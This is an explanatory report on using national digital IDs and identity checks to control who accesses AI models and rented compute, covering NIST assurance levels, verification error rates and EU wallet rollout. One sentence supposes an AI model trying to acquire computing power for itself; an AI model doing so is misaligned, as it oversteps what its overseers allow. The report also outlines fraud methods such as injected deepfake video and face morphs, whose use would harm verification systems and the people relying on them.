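# National digital ID and identity checks on access to AI models and cloud computing

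## What an identity check on AI access has to establish

An identity check on AI access is any step an AI company or cloud provider takes to establish who is behind an account. Ordinary sign-up establishes very little. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, it involves an email address, an internet address and a registration form, with no question about nationality. Companies now ask some customers for more. OpenAI sometimes wants a copy of a government-issued ID, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, and Anthropic has a contractor, Persona, collect and hold an ID document and a selfie.

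Many countries already have a national digital ID, a state-issued or state-recognised credential that people can use to prove who they are online. AI companies could ask for one at sign-up. Whether this would help depends on what the check has to establish, and a person's name is only one of several things.

### Two points of control

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, describes two places where an identity check could be made. One is the account through which a customer uses a finished model, either by typing into an app or by writing software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API). The AI company keeps the model on its own machines. The models that worry governments are frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time.

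The other place for an identity check is the contract to rent compute, the computing power (mostly AI chips in data centres) that trains and runs models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a compute customer as someone who rents hardware and decides what to run on it, which excludes someone who uses a model that the provider has already set up.

An AI company can read each request and decide whether to answer it, while a cloud provider mostly sees billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably enough to recognise the training of a frontier model and measure the compute it used. It would not show what data went into the training, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, unless the provider could look inside the customer's code and data. A cloud provider therefore has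 to rely more on knowing who the customer is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) pointed out that a cloud provider can cut a customer off at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

The two points overlap in practice. Amazon and Google offer other companies' models on their cloud platforms and hold the customers' accounts there. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may have less direct information about the user or the purpose of a request when the request comes through a third party's platform.

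### Whom the checks should stop, and whom they should let in

The most familiar worry is that someone will misuse a capable model by asking it for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. BlueDot Impact gives the example of a model that finds security holes in a bank's systems. A genuine security firm should have access to it and an unknown entity in North Korea should not, though both might type the same request.

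A second worry is distillation, in which a developer copies a stronger model by training its own on a large number of the stronger model's answers. Desai (2026), in *The Access Layer Is Now a National Security Asset*, reports that three Chinese laboratories ran about 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models through roughly 24,000 fake accounts. Desai is chief executive of Prove, which sells identity verification. Such accusations can be hard for outsiders to check. US officials have accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help build Kimi K3. Moonshot denies it, and, according to ID Tech Wire's *AI Update*, the officials published no technical evidence that others could verify.

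The law also bars some customers whatever their intentions, because they are under sanctions or export restrictions. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. When Egan and Heim wrote, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and US cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting them. Egan and Heim also mention the possibility of an AI model trying to acquire computing power for itself. A rule that every renter must be a legitimate legal entity would also target that case.

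A check has to establish different things for each of these aims. An attacker may need only one account for one evening. Copying takes many exchanges, and Desai's figures come to about 670 per account, so a rule of one account per real person would make copying much more expensive even if it kept no particular individual out. Export law applies according to what a customer is, such as a foreign national or a listed company, regardless of how the customer behaves.

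Checks can also widen access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security workers capabilities that the company withholds from the general public. In April 2026 OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was then giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI reasoned that risk depends on the user as well as the model. A company that can tell defenders from attackers can give defenders capabilities that it would consider too risky to give everyone.

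### Some terms

Know your customer (KYC) is the duty to establish who a customer is and what risk they pose before serving them. Governments first imposed it on banks. It requires more than most AI companies mean by "verified accounts". *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, separates full KYC from authenticated accounts with traceable requests. A provider with only the latter can trace a request to an account but may know almost nothing about the person who opened the account.

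The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the definitions that American agencies use. In NIST's *Glossary*, identity proofing is the process of collecting, validating and verifying information about a person until there is some assurance that the claimed identity is theirs. It has three parts:

- Resolution: collect enough information to single out one individual in the population.
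- Validation: confirm that the evidence is authentic and accurate, and that it relates to a real person.
- Verification: confirm that the applicant is that person.

Validation should detect a forged passport, and verification should detect a thief using a genuine one, which would pass validation. In synthetic identity fraud, someone combines pieces of personal information to fabricate a person and tries to get through all three steps.

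Authentication comes afterwards, at every login, when the user shows possession and control of something the provider has tied to the account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. NIST grades proofing and authentication on separate scales, called assurance levels, because one can be strong while the other is weak. For example, a strict passport check at sign-up does little to protect an account with a guessable password.

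With a national digital ID, the issuer checks a person's identity once, and the AI company or cloud provider becomes a relying party, a service that accepts the issuer's confirmation of who the user is. Digital ID systems differ in who issues the ID and whether people must use it. Estonia's electronic ID is mandatory for all residents, according to *Exploring the global digital ID landscape* (2025) from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. In some Scandinavian countries, people use digital IDs from their banks, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European Union is adding a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds credentials. Its use is voluntary, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* from RIA, the Estonian authority responsible for the wallet.

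### Five questions

A provider that wants to know whom it is serving has to answer five questions:

1. Does this person exist, and is this them?
2. Are they eligible?
3. Do they act for a company, and if so, who owns it?
4. Is the verified person the one using the account?
5. What happens after a breach?

Proofing deals with the first by confirming that a person is real and establishing their name, and perhaps their date of birth and nationality. A national digital ID should be strongest here, because the issuer has already done this work.

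Eligibility depends on a rule that somebody has to write. If the rule is simple, such as "no foreign nationals", a credential that shows nationality can provide much of the evidence needed. Often, though, eligibility is a matter of judgement. For Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and how far the applicant could strengthen the wider security community. Applicants may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. National IDs don't record that permission, which comes from the system's owner and may cover only a single job.

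Identity checks are harder to apply to companies, which are the largest customers for both models and compute. OpenAI treats business verification and identity verification as separate checks, and some of its products require only one. For the business check, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires details such as the organisation's legal name and its registered or operating address. These details can show that a company exists, but they may not reveal its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. A shell company, which is legally registered but has no real business, can hide that person. Verifying the identity of the employee who fills in the form does little to reveal the owner. NIST's guidelines on digital identity do not cover this problem, because the "subject" in them is always a natural person.

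The fourth question is easy to overlook. Authentication shows that whoever is logging in holds the right password or key, but a customer can lend or sell a key. Much API traffic also comes from unattended software, with nobody present to verify. OpenAI forbids members of Trusted Access for Cyber to resell their access, pass it through to others or build it into products for outside customers, and it tells organisations to reserve a separate workspace for approved internal users. These contract terms work to the extent that OpenAI notices when a customer breaks them.

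After a breach, the provider needs records and a way to act on them. *Beyond Training* found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can opt to have nothing kept. Google's Vertex AI has a standard monitoring tier of 90 days. An investigator who arrives after the logs are gone may have a verified name but no requests to connect it to. Providers can suspend the account, and BlueDot Impact suggests that they also report suspicious activity to the police, as banks do. But a suspended user can open another account. To ban the person, the provider has to recognise them when they come back, and a credential that each person can hold only once would be a real help. The provider would not even need a name, because it could use a pseudonymous identifier, which NIST describes as a meaningless but unique code that lets a service connect one person's visits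 without learning anything else about them.

### What would count as workable

A check is workable if it admits few people it should refuse, refuses few people it should admit, has a bearable cost and delay, and produces a result that someone can enforce.

A check that catches more harmful applicants tends to turn away more harmless ones too, and nearly all applicants are harmless. In a hypothetical case, a million people apply and 100 of them mean harm. If the check catches 95% of the harmful applicants and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest, it lets in five dangerous people and shuts out 9,999 innocent ones. Whether this is a good result depends on the harm, because one account may be enough to attack a hospital, while five are of little use for copying a model.

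Wrong refusals also come from rules about which documents are accepted. Anthropic's check does not accept temporary paper IDs or digital or mobile IDs, including mobile driver's licences, so a real person with no other ID to hand fails. This means at least one leading AI company currently rejects the kind of credential that is supposed to help. OpenAI says it can make no exceptions to its ID process.

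The provider pays for the identity check, and BlueDot Impact warns that the effort involved could put some people and businesses off using AI at all. The check also adds a privacy risk, because people tell chatbots things they might tell a therapist, and a leak of those conversations is much worse when a verified identity is attached.

Enforceability is whether a refusal has any effect. A provider that blocks a country by internet address can barely enforce the block because, as the R Street Institute notes, anyone can buy a virtual private network that disguises their location. A court order against a customer abroad may be no easier to enforce.

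### Is identity the missing piece?

People who approach the problem from the identity industry tend to think identity checks can control access to AI. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers. According to Desai, it did so because it could not verify nationality across its API and therefore could not block only foreign nationals. (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said only that the company had to disable the models for everyone to ensure compliance.) Desai proposes a credential that proves nationality alone, an approach engineers call selective disclosure, so that the AI company has no passport scan or face image to store. On the compute side, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly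 presents know-your-customer (KYC) checks on large cloud customers as a natural extension of their success in finance.

The opposing view is that identity was never the main problem. The R Street Institute points out that the June order did not stop an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner. It adds that the US law behind KYC covers money laundering and terrorist financing and does not apply to AI companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that the problem is who sets the tiers of access, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. It also argues that the debate focuses too much on closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, without an account that could be checked.

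The two camps are partly answering different questions from the list of five. The R Street Institute complains that sign-up forms include no question about nationality, a gap that Desai's credential could fill. The credential would not prevent the forwarded answers the institute also describes, because the American in its example would pass any proofing process. The value of better proofing therefore depends on how the wrong people get in. It would keep out those who invent an identity, but it would do much less about those who use their own names, borrow someone else's account or download a model instead.

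## How online checks tie a person to an identity

An AI company or cloud provider usually deals with customers through a browser or a phone, so it can't inspect a physical ID document. It still has to find out whether the evidence of identity is real and belongs to the applicant. Applicants can provide that evidence online in three ways: by photographing an ID document and taking a selfie, by reading the chip in an electronic passport with a phone, or by presenting a national digital ID. Software judges photos by how they look, but for a chip or digital ID it checks a digital signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered the data.

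### A photo of a document and a selfie

The applicant photographs an ID card and then their own face. Both pictures go to the provider or its contractor, whose software does three things:

- Document check: it looks for the layout and security features of that type of document and for signs of tampering. If the card has a barcode or machine-readable strip, it compares the data there with the printed text.
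- Face match: it scores how similar the selfie is to the portrait on the card, and accepts scores above a fixed threshold.
- Liveness detection: it looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, as opposed to a printout, a mask or a screen. Active systems have the user do something, such as turn their head. Passive systems only analyse the image.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) also require the provider to compare the name, an official number and other details with a reliable source, such as the records of the agency that issued the card. This guards well against invented people, but the provider needs access to the records. A US company can look up American driver's licences through a service of the state motor vehicle agencies, but it may have nothing comparable for a customer abroad.

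An attacker has to defeat only some of these checks. Someone who puts their own portrait on a forged card is a living person whose face matches the card, so only the document check and the records lookup can stop them. Someone with a stolen card has a genuine document but has to get past the face match and liveness detection. Honest applicants have to pass every check, so adding checks raises the number of wrong refusals faster than one might expect from the security gained.

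Generative AI has made two kinds of fraud easier. An attacker can hold a synthetic face up to the camera, which is a presentation attack, or feed forged video into the connection between the camera and the provider's server, which is an injection attack. NIST warns that every kind of remote proofing is somewhat vulnerable to injection, including a live video call with a trained agent. Liveness detection helps because the forged video must also look alive, but NIST does not consider it sufficient. In its guidelines, NIST tells providers to look for virtual cameras and tampered phones. On video calls, the agent has to make random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face.

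### The chip in a passport

The chip in an electronic passport holds the owner's name, date of birth, nationality, passport number and portrait. The applicant uses a phone to photograph the data page, which has the details needed to unlock the chip, and then holds the passport against the phone. The phone reads the chip by short-range radio and sends the data to the provider.

The issuing country's passport authority has signed this data with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. Changing one letter of the name makes the check fail.

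The provider also has to know that the public key really belongs to that country, because an attacker could sign a fake passport with their own key. Each country uses a root key to sign certificates for the keys that sign its passports. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards, runs a Public Key Directory where countries share these certificates and lists of the ones they have revoked. Participation is voluntary, and some countries do not take part. A provider that can't get a trustworthy copy of a country's root key can read the chip but can't confirm that the data is genuine.

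A valid signature shows that the country issued the data, but someone could have copied that data and its signature onto another chip. Many passports guard against this with a private key that never leaves the original chip. The provider sends the chip a random number to sign, and a copy cannot sign it without the key. ICAO's standard makes this protection optional.

The provider still has to connect the passport to the person holding it, because a passport has no PIN that only its owner knows. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* therefore call for a further check, such as a face match or a code sent by post to the owner's address. The face match uses the official digital portrait, which is better than a photo of a laminated card.

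So a thief who looks like the owner could still get through, and so could a good enough synthetic face. The signature also can't correct mistakes that the passport office made at enrolment. Where applicants bring their own photo, two people can submit a morph, a blend of their faces, and the office will then sign a portrait that either of them can match. The signature on a stolen passport also remains valid, because the revocation lists in the directory cover signing keys and not individual passports.

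### A national digital ID

One of the two ways to present a national digital ID is to log in through an identity provider, which may be a state agency or a state-recognised bank. The AI company's website sends the user to the identity provider, where they log in with, for example, a card and a PIN. The identity provider then sends the company a signed message with the user's name and any other details the scheme allows. The company checks the signature and confirms that the message is recent and meant for its own service, without handling an identity document or an image of the user's face.

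A central identity provider is involved in every login. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, points out in *Digital identity wallets* (2025) that such a provider can learn which services each person uses, and that the whole system depends on its security. Some systems have several identity providers that recognise each other's users. The security of these systems depends on the weakest provider, which could create false credentials for users of the others.

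The other way is a wallet. The issuer signs the credential once and the user keeps it on their phone. To identify the user, the AI company sends a list of the details it needs and a random number. The user approves with a PIN or fingerprint. The phone then signs the random number with a private key kept in protected hardware, and returns that signature with the signed details. The issuer's signature shows that the details are genuine, and the phone's signature shows that the credential is on that device. The company should also check that the issuer hasn't revoked the credential. It doesn't have to contact the issuer about each user. A wallet also allows selective disclosure, such as proving nationality alone.

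Most Europeans can't do this yet. Each EU country has to issue its own wallet by the end of 2026 and recognise those of the others, according to the European Commission's *Q&A Digital Identity*. Only three countries had delivered one by September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official responsible for the project said that practically no country would meet the December 24 deadline.

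The weak points of both kinds of digital ID are enrolment and the device, and a forged picture does not work against either kind. If the issuer gave the credential to the wrong person, every service that accepts it will misidentify that person. The mistake can also spread to new credentials, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* (2015) lets an issuer rely on an existing digital ID of the same assurance level without checking the person's identity again.

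A thief may have both the owner's phone and the PIN. A criminal can also start a login and talk the victim into approving it. Or the owner may lend the phone to someone, in which case every signature is valid even though the wrong person is using the account.

### Assurance levels

The US and the EU both grade identity checks, though they grade somewhat different things. NIST has three identity assurance levels (IALs) for proofing:

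- IAL1 is meant to stop attacks that scale easily, such as automated sign-ups, and to protect against synthetic identities.
- IAL2 requires more evidence and is meant to stop targeted attacks as well, including basic forgeries and the use of stolen documents.
- IAL3 requires a trained agent to attend the session on site and the provider to collect a biometric, such as a face image or fingerprint. The agent may appear by video, but only at a kiosk or device that the provider controls.

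An identity assurance level (IAL) depends partly on the evidence, which NIST grades as fair, strong or superior. A phone account is fair and a plastic driver's licence is strong. Electronic passports, mobile driver's licences and the EU wallet's identity credential are superior, because the issuer's digital signature protects their data. IAL1 requires one piece of evidence of any grade. IAL2 requires one superior piece, two strong pieces, or one strong and one fair.

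The same passport can count for more or less depending on how the provider reads it. NIST allows a provider that can't check the digital signature to treat superior evidence as strong. A photographed passport and a selfie therefore reach only IAL1 unless the applicant adds something else. If the provider reads the chip and matches the face, the passport reaches IAL2. A wallet reaches IAL2 without a face match, because the user can unlock it with a PIN or fingerprint.

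The EU's electronic identification law, known as eIDAS, sets its levels as low, substantial and high. They apply to a digital ID as a whole, including enrolment and login. The European Commission's regulation requires at least one authentication factor, such as a password, for low and two factors of different kinds for substantial. High also requires protection against copying and against highly capable attackers, and an enrolment process that compares the applicant's physical features with an official source. The 2024 law that created the EU wallet requires that wallet to meet the high level.

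| Method, used online | US proofing level | EU level |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of one document and a selfie | IAL1, or IAL2 with further evidence | None as a company's own check; as enrolment for a digital ID, closest to substantial |
| Passport chip and a face match | IAL2 | None as a company's own check; as enrolment, closest to high |
| Login through an identity provider | Whatever level the identity provider reached when it enrolled the user | Low, substantial or high, depending on the scheme |
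| EU wallet | IAL2 | High |

An AI company cannot reach IAL3 by checking a customer who is at home. If it needs that level, it has to rely on an identity provider that checked the person on site, or arrange an on-site check itself.

Many AI companies may not need a level above IAL1, which is meant to limit attacks such as copying a model through thousands of accounts. Even a code sent by post would slow such an attack. NIST considers mailed codes a reasonable deterrent against high-volume fraud, although a relative could intercept one. Stopping a determined individual who needs only one account requires a higher level.

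NIST rates logins by authentication assurance level (AAL). A password alone can meet AAL1, AAL2 requires two factors, and AAL3 requires a login that resists phishing and a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off the device. The EU requires that the owner of a high-level ID be able to reliably protect it against use by others. These requirements help owners keep other people out, but they don't stop an owner from willingly letting someone else log in.

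The EU levels also cover employees who act for a company. At the substantial level, an official register must record the link between the employee and the company. At the high level, the employee must have an identity at that level and the company must have a unique identifier. The employee can delegate the role to someone else but remains accountable. These rules would help a cloud provider confirm that it is dealing with an authorised representative. However, as with OpenAI's business check, the required company details, such as the legal form and registration number, may not reveal the beneficial owner.

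### How often the checks go wrong

The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Vendors submitted systems to a test facility in Maryland, which measured face matching, document checks and liveness detection separately.

Face matching did best. The facility used 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 systems met the department's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three others failed to match more than half of the genuine users. Some had trouble at the earlier step of cropping the portrait from the document.

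In the test, the median system falsely matched impostors 11 times as often when they were demographically similar to the document's owner, and only seven of the 16 systems kept such matches to an acceptable level. These figures are more realistic, because someone choosing among stolen documents would naturally pick one with a similar face. The best systems still performed well. One vendor, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such attempts, or 0.02%.

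Results for liveness detection varied widely. Of 12 passive systems, eight refused acceptably few genuine users, but only one caught enough attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Three of the six active systems caught enough. One of these, from Identy.io, stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, but it also refused about 6% of genuine users. All these figures are for presentation attacks, so they don't show how well a product resists injected video.

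Document checks did worst. The facility used licences from Maryland and California, along with fakes supplied through a government forensic laboratory. Five of the seven systems accepted too many fakes and four refused too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One refused more than 97% of the genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes. Microblink, whose system was the only one to meet every threshold, reports that it accepted 0.88% of fakes and refused 3.15% of genuine documents. A company with customers all over the world has to recognise far more designs than those of two American states.

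The table compares some of the better results with the worst error rates that NIST permits.

| Check | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Face match, Paravision | under 0.01% | under 0.08% |
| Face match, US limit | 0.01% | 1% |
| Passive liveness, Paravision | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Active liveness, Idemia | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Liveness, US limit | 7% | no limit given |
| Document check, Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% |
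| Document check, fewest wrong refusals | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Document check, US limit | 10% | 10% |

A document check can comply with the US standard while accepting one forgery in ten. The limit for face matching is a thousand times stricter. Even when a selfie check advertises its face-matching accuracy, most of its errors may come from the document check.

Error rates can also differ widely between groups of people, which an average doesn't show. NIST requires that a face-matching system's error rates for any demographic group be no more than 25% worse than its overall rates. Error rates also varied significantly between smartphone models in an earlier round of the department's tests, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

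### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000,000 people apply for accounts and 1,000 of them are impostors, meaning they use an invented identity or someone else's. Suppose also that the check admits 2% of impostors and refuses 3% of honest applicants.

- Impostors admitted: 2% of 1,000, or 20.
- Honest people refused: 3% of 999,000, or 29,970.

The company refuses 30,950 people, of whom 980 are impostors. The check stops 98% of impostors, but about 97 of every 100 refusals are mistakes. Staff have to deal with the people refused by mistake, or the company loses them as customers.

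Letting everyone try twice would help honest applicants a great deal. If the second result didn't depend on the first, only about 900 honest people would fail both times, while the number of impostors admitted would rise to about 40. In practice, a scratched card will probably fail again and a good forgery will probably pass again, so a second try would change both numbers by less.

At the measured error rates, if all 1,000 impostors used forgeries like those in the Maryland test, Microblink's document check would accept about 9 of them and refuse about 31,500 honest people. The system with the fewest wrong refusals would accept 138 impostors and refuse about 6,000 honest people. A company selling ordinary chat subscriptions might well prefer that system, but one that gives vetted users powerful hacking tools should prefer Microblink's.

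Recognising a banned user who returns under another name takes a different search, which compares the new face with every face on file. NIST allows up to one false hit per 1,000 searches, which could mean 1,000 false hits for a million applicants. It also forbids refusing anyone because of a hit until a human has reviewed the case, since the matching face may belong to the applicant's twin.

### What a signed credential fixes

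Checking the issuer's digital signature removes nearly all the errors of the document check. A forger can't produce that signature, so a fake fails however good it looks. Honest people no longer fail because of glare, a worn card or a design that the software can't recognize. This is a large improvement, since document checks had the worst results in the Maryland test.

Reading a passport's chip does not remove the errors of the selfie check. Suppose that all 1,000 impostors in the example have stolen passports. If they show their own faces, a system at the US limit of one false match in 10,000 would probably admit none of them. If they choose passports whose owners look like them, and false matches become 11 times as common, it would admit about one. Synthetic faces are the greater danger. If each impostor had a fake that the face matcher accepted, liveness detection that misses 1.7% of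 attacks would let in 17, and detection at the US limit of 7% would let in up to 70.

A wallet removes the selfie from the sign-up as well, so these errors can occur only when the issuer enrols the person. Bad enrolment, stolen phones and lent phones remain problems, and the Maryland test did not measure them. How common they are depends on the issuer's procedures and on how much someone would pay to use another person's account.

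Some people have no digital credential. If 100,000 of the million applicants in the example had none, a company that accepted only digital credentials would turn away more than three times as many honest people as the selfie check. The company could offer them the selfie check, but impostors could choose it too. Adding a wallet option while keeping a weak selfie check therefore makes sign-up more convenient for honest users but not much harder for impostors. NIST requires that all the options a provider offers give comparable assurance overall.

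Signed credentials also depend on the mathematics behind the signatures. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect passports or digital IDs. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that NIST's post-quantum standards, which cover newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

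If someone learned to forge a country's signatures, they could create a credential in anyone's name, and it would pass a signature check. Credentials in a digital wallet would be faster to replace than passports. An issuer can replace wallet credentials with a software update and new signatures, provided that the phones and the services that accept the credentials support the new algorithm. The country would have to print new passports, and the old ones are often valid for ten years.

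## Countries with and without strong digital ID

Only customers who have a signed credential can use it in place of the selfie check. A country's digital ID is useful to an AI company or cloud provider if most adults there hold it, its assurance level is high enough, and foreign private companies can rely on it. Where access depends on citizenship, the credential also has to show nationality.

The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has no national digital ID. Its states issue driving licences, and some also issue mobile versions for phones. NIST puts mobile licences in its top grade of evidence, so they would work well for identity proofing. But foreign residents can hold driving licences, so a licence doesn't show that its holder is American.

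A 2014 EU law set rules for using digital IDs across borders but did not require any country to offer one. The European Commission says that, as a result, some countries have a digital ID and others don't, and some existing systems don't work abroad. The EU wallet should close these gaps.

### Holding a country's ID without being its citizen

Many national systems cover foreigners. Estonia's electronic ID covers foreign residents, and its e-Residency programme gives a digital ID to foreigners. India's Aadhaar covers residents and does not prove citizenship. EU countries will offer their wallets to residents as well as citizens.

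This is convenient for most purposes, since a Brazilian engineer living in Tallinn can prove her identity as easily as her Estonian colleagues can. But a provider that has to apply a nationality rule can't infer nationality from the country that issued the credential, because it would mistake every e-resident for an Estonian citizen. It has to request nationality separately, which works only if the issuer recorded it.

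Some EU countries will give wallets to children from the age of 12 and others only to adults, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring of EU-level recommendations 2025* (2026). The Commission has designed a separate age-verification app, which proves that the user is over 18 and reveals nothing else. Six countries were planning to pilot it. An AI company could use the app to keep children away from adult content, but not to recognise a banned user or apply a nationality rule.

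### How many EU countries have a wallet

There is no final count because the December 24 deadline has not passed. Other sources are consistent with Euronews's September count of three countries out of 27. RIA reported that three had applied for official approval of their wallets by May. The software vendor iGrant's tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, listed three wallets in production on October 26. *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reported that Romania launched its ROWallet around the start of September.

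These counts seem to contradict the Latvian official who said in December that practically no country would be on time. The difference may depend on what counts as a wallet. Denmark's app, for example, can already verify identity and age but lacks some of the functions that the EU requires. Certification is also unfinished. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened a consultation on a draft certification scheme in April, according to the European Commission, and is helping countries set up national schemes. In December, the Latvian official told the broadcaster LSM that the Commission was still working on certification requirements, Daily Baltic reported. So a country could have a downloadable app but no certified wallet yet. European Commission rules provide for a list of certified wallets, which will eventually supply the official count.

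The Commission's own review in June was much more optimistic. Of the 42 recommendations on digital policy it assessed, it found "significant progress" only on the wallet. It cited measures of preparation, namely that all member states were developing wallets and that pilots in 2025 had involved more than 300 organisations. But a report on an EU test event, which Biometric Update quoted in April, found that fewer than a quarter of member states had taken part with working wallet applications, and predicted that only a limited number would meet the deadline.

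Germany will miss the date by at least nine days. Its wallet, d-you, should start on January 2, 2027 with about 40 partners from business, research and government, according to Reuters' *Wildberger* (2026). It will hold the national identity card first and driving licences later. Privacy advocates and security experts have raised concerns, which the ministry rejects. Leisegang (2026) wrote in *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“* that the government could still postpone the launch if security risks remain. The January date still stood in late November, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *D-You* (2026).

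The table shows where ten European countries stood. Norway is outside the EU and has an extra year.

| Country | Wallet or app | Position | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | ROWallet | Launched | September 2026 | Liang |
| Italy | IT-Wallet | Listed as "live / pending"; people activate it with an electronic identity card or SPID, a national login with 41.5 million registered users | August 2026 | iGrant's tracker |
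| Denmark | AltID | Verifies identity and age; not yet a full EU wallet | October 2026 | iGrant's tracker |
| Poland | mObywatel | Nearly 10 million users; government has promised EU wallet functions by the end of 2026 | September 2026 | iGrant's tracker |
| Austria | eAusweise | Existing app; government has confirmed an upgrade to an EU wallet | October 2026 | iGrant's tracker |
| Germany | d-you | Launch planned for January 2, 2027 | November 2026 | IT Finanzmagazin |
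| Latvia | National wallet | Expected in the first half of 2027 | December 2026 | Daily Baltic |
| Sweden | National wallet | First version due on a test platform in December 2026 | October 2026 | iGrant's tracker |
| Estonia | National wallet | Choosing a supplier; contract likely around May 2027 | July 2026 | RIA |
| Norway | Digital lommebok | Public testing; deadline December 2027 | October 2026 | iGrant's tracker |

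Some countries that are late to introduce a wallet already have strong digital ID. Estonia is near the bottom of the table despite its mandatory electronic ID, and Swedes and Norwegians use BankID, a digital ID from their banks. These countries may have less reason to hurry because their existing systems work. The delay is inconvenient for an AI company, which would need a separate connection to each national system until the wallets arrive.

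Enrolment also varies widely. SPID's registered users make up roughly 70% of Italy's population of about 59 million, while mObywatel reaches a little over a quarter of Poland's population of about 37 million. A company that required mObywatel from Polish customers would turn most of them away. The EU wants every citizen to have the option of a digital ID by 2030, but using one will remain voluntary, so the share of people with a wallet could stay well below 100%.

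Assurance levels are less of a problem. iGrant's tracker covers 37 European jurisdictions, and 28 of them are aiming for the EU's high level.

### Who has to accept the wallets

Public services that require electronic identification must accept EU wallets from the end of 2026. Private services must do so from the end of 2027, but only if they require electronic identification and fall into one of the categories in the law. RIA gives banking, telecommunications, healthcare, energy, transport and education as examples. The exact scope still depends on further EU rules and national legislation.

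RIA's examples don't include AI companies or cloud providers, though the list isn't exhaustive. Even if the law does cover them, the duty probably wouldn't affect a chatbot that asks only for an email address, because it doesn't require electronic identification. Other private services can choose to accept wallets.

To start accepting them, a company has to:

- enter itself in a register of relying parties
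- apply for access certificates, which show the wallet who is asking for data
- connect its own systems to the wallet

Estonia expects a first version of its register around the turn of the year, and companies can't register until it is ready. In July, RIA was still working out how to issue the access certificates. Intermediaries will also be able to register, so an American AI company might prefer to pay one to handle the connection. The report on the EU test event called this part of the system a weak point. It found that companies were willing to take part but wanted clear standards, a predictable way to join and enough users to make it worthwhile.

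Denmark, France, Germany, Moldova, Norway, Poland and Switzerland run public test environments where companies can try out credential checks, according to iGrant's tracker. Switzerland's is open to anyone.

### Could American companies just accept foreign IDs?

Governments have designed these systems mainly for domestic services, with little or no thought for foreign businesses such as AI companies in California. Latvia's wallet will hold identity cards, disability certificates and school records, and public services are the first required to accept it. German banks hope to use d-you to identify new customers.

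Still, that company could technically use them, since it can check a digital signature from anywhere. The EU wallet is especially attractive because one set of standards should eventually cover 27 countries. Passports also weaken the argument that the lack of an American digital ID is decisive, since Americans with a passport can prove their nationality with its chip. They would need a face match as well, and many people don't have a passport.

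A company can't make people use the ID of the country they really come from. If it required a digital ID wallet from customers in the EU but accepted a photographed driving licence from Americans, an impostor in Europe could disguise their location, claim to be American and submit a forged licence. To close this gap, the company would need an equally strong check for Americans, such as a mobile driving licence or a passport chip.

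Customers legally barred because of their nationality have even less reason to cooperate. China introduced a national internet ID in July 2025, but a Chinese laboratory trying to copy an American model would not volunteer Chinese credentials. If an American company accepted them, it would also have to trust the Chinese authorities not to issue credentials to invented people.

Foreign IDs are more promising where the customer wants to be identified. A German security researcher applying for a trusted access programme has good reason to present a d-you credential, which gives the company stronger evidence than a photo of an identity card. The company could reserve its riskiest capabilities for people from any country who can provide evidence of that quality, and leave ordinary chat open to everyone. People from countries without a suitable digital ID would need another way to qualify, such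 as a passport chip or an in-person check.

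## Identity checks for access to AI models

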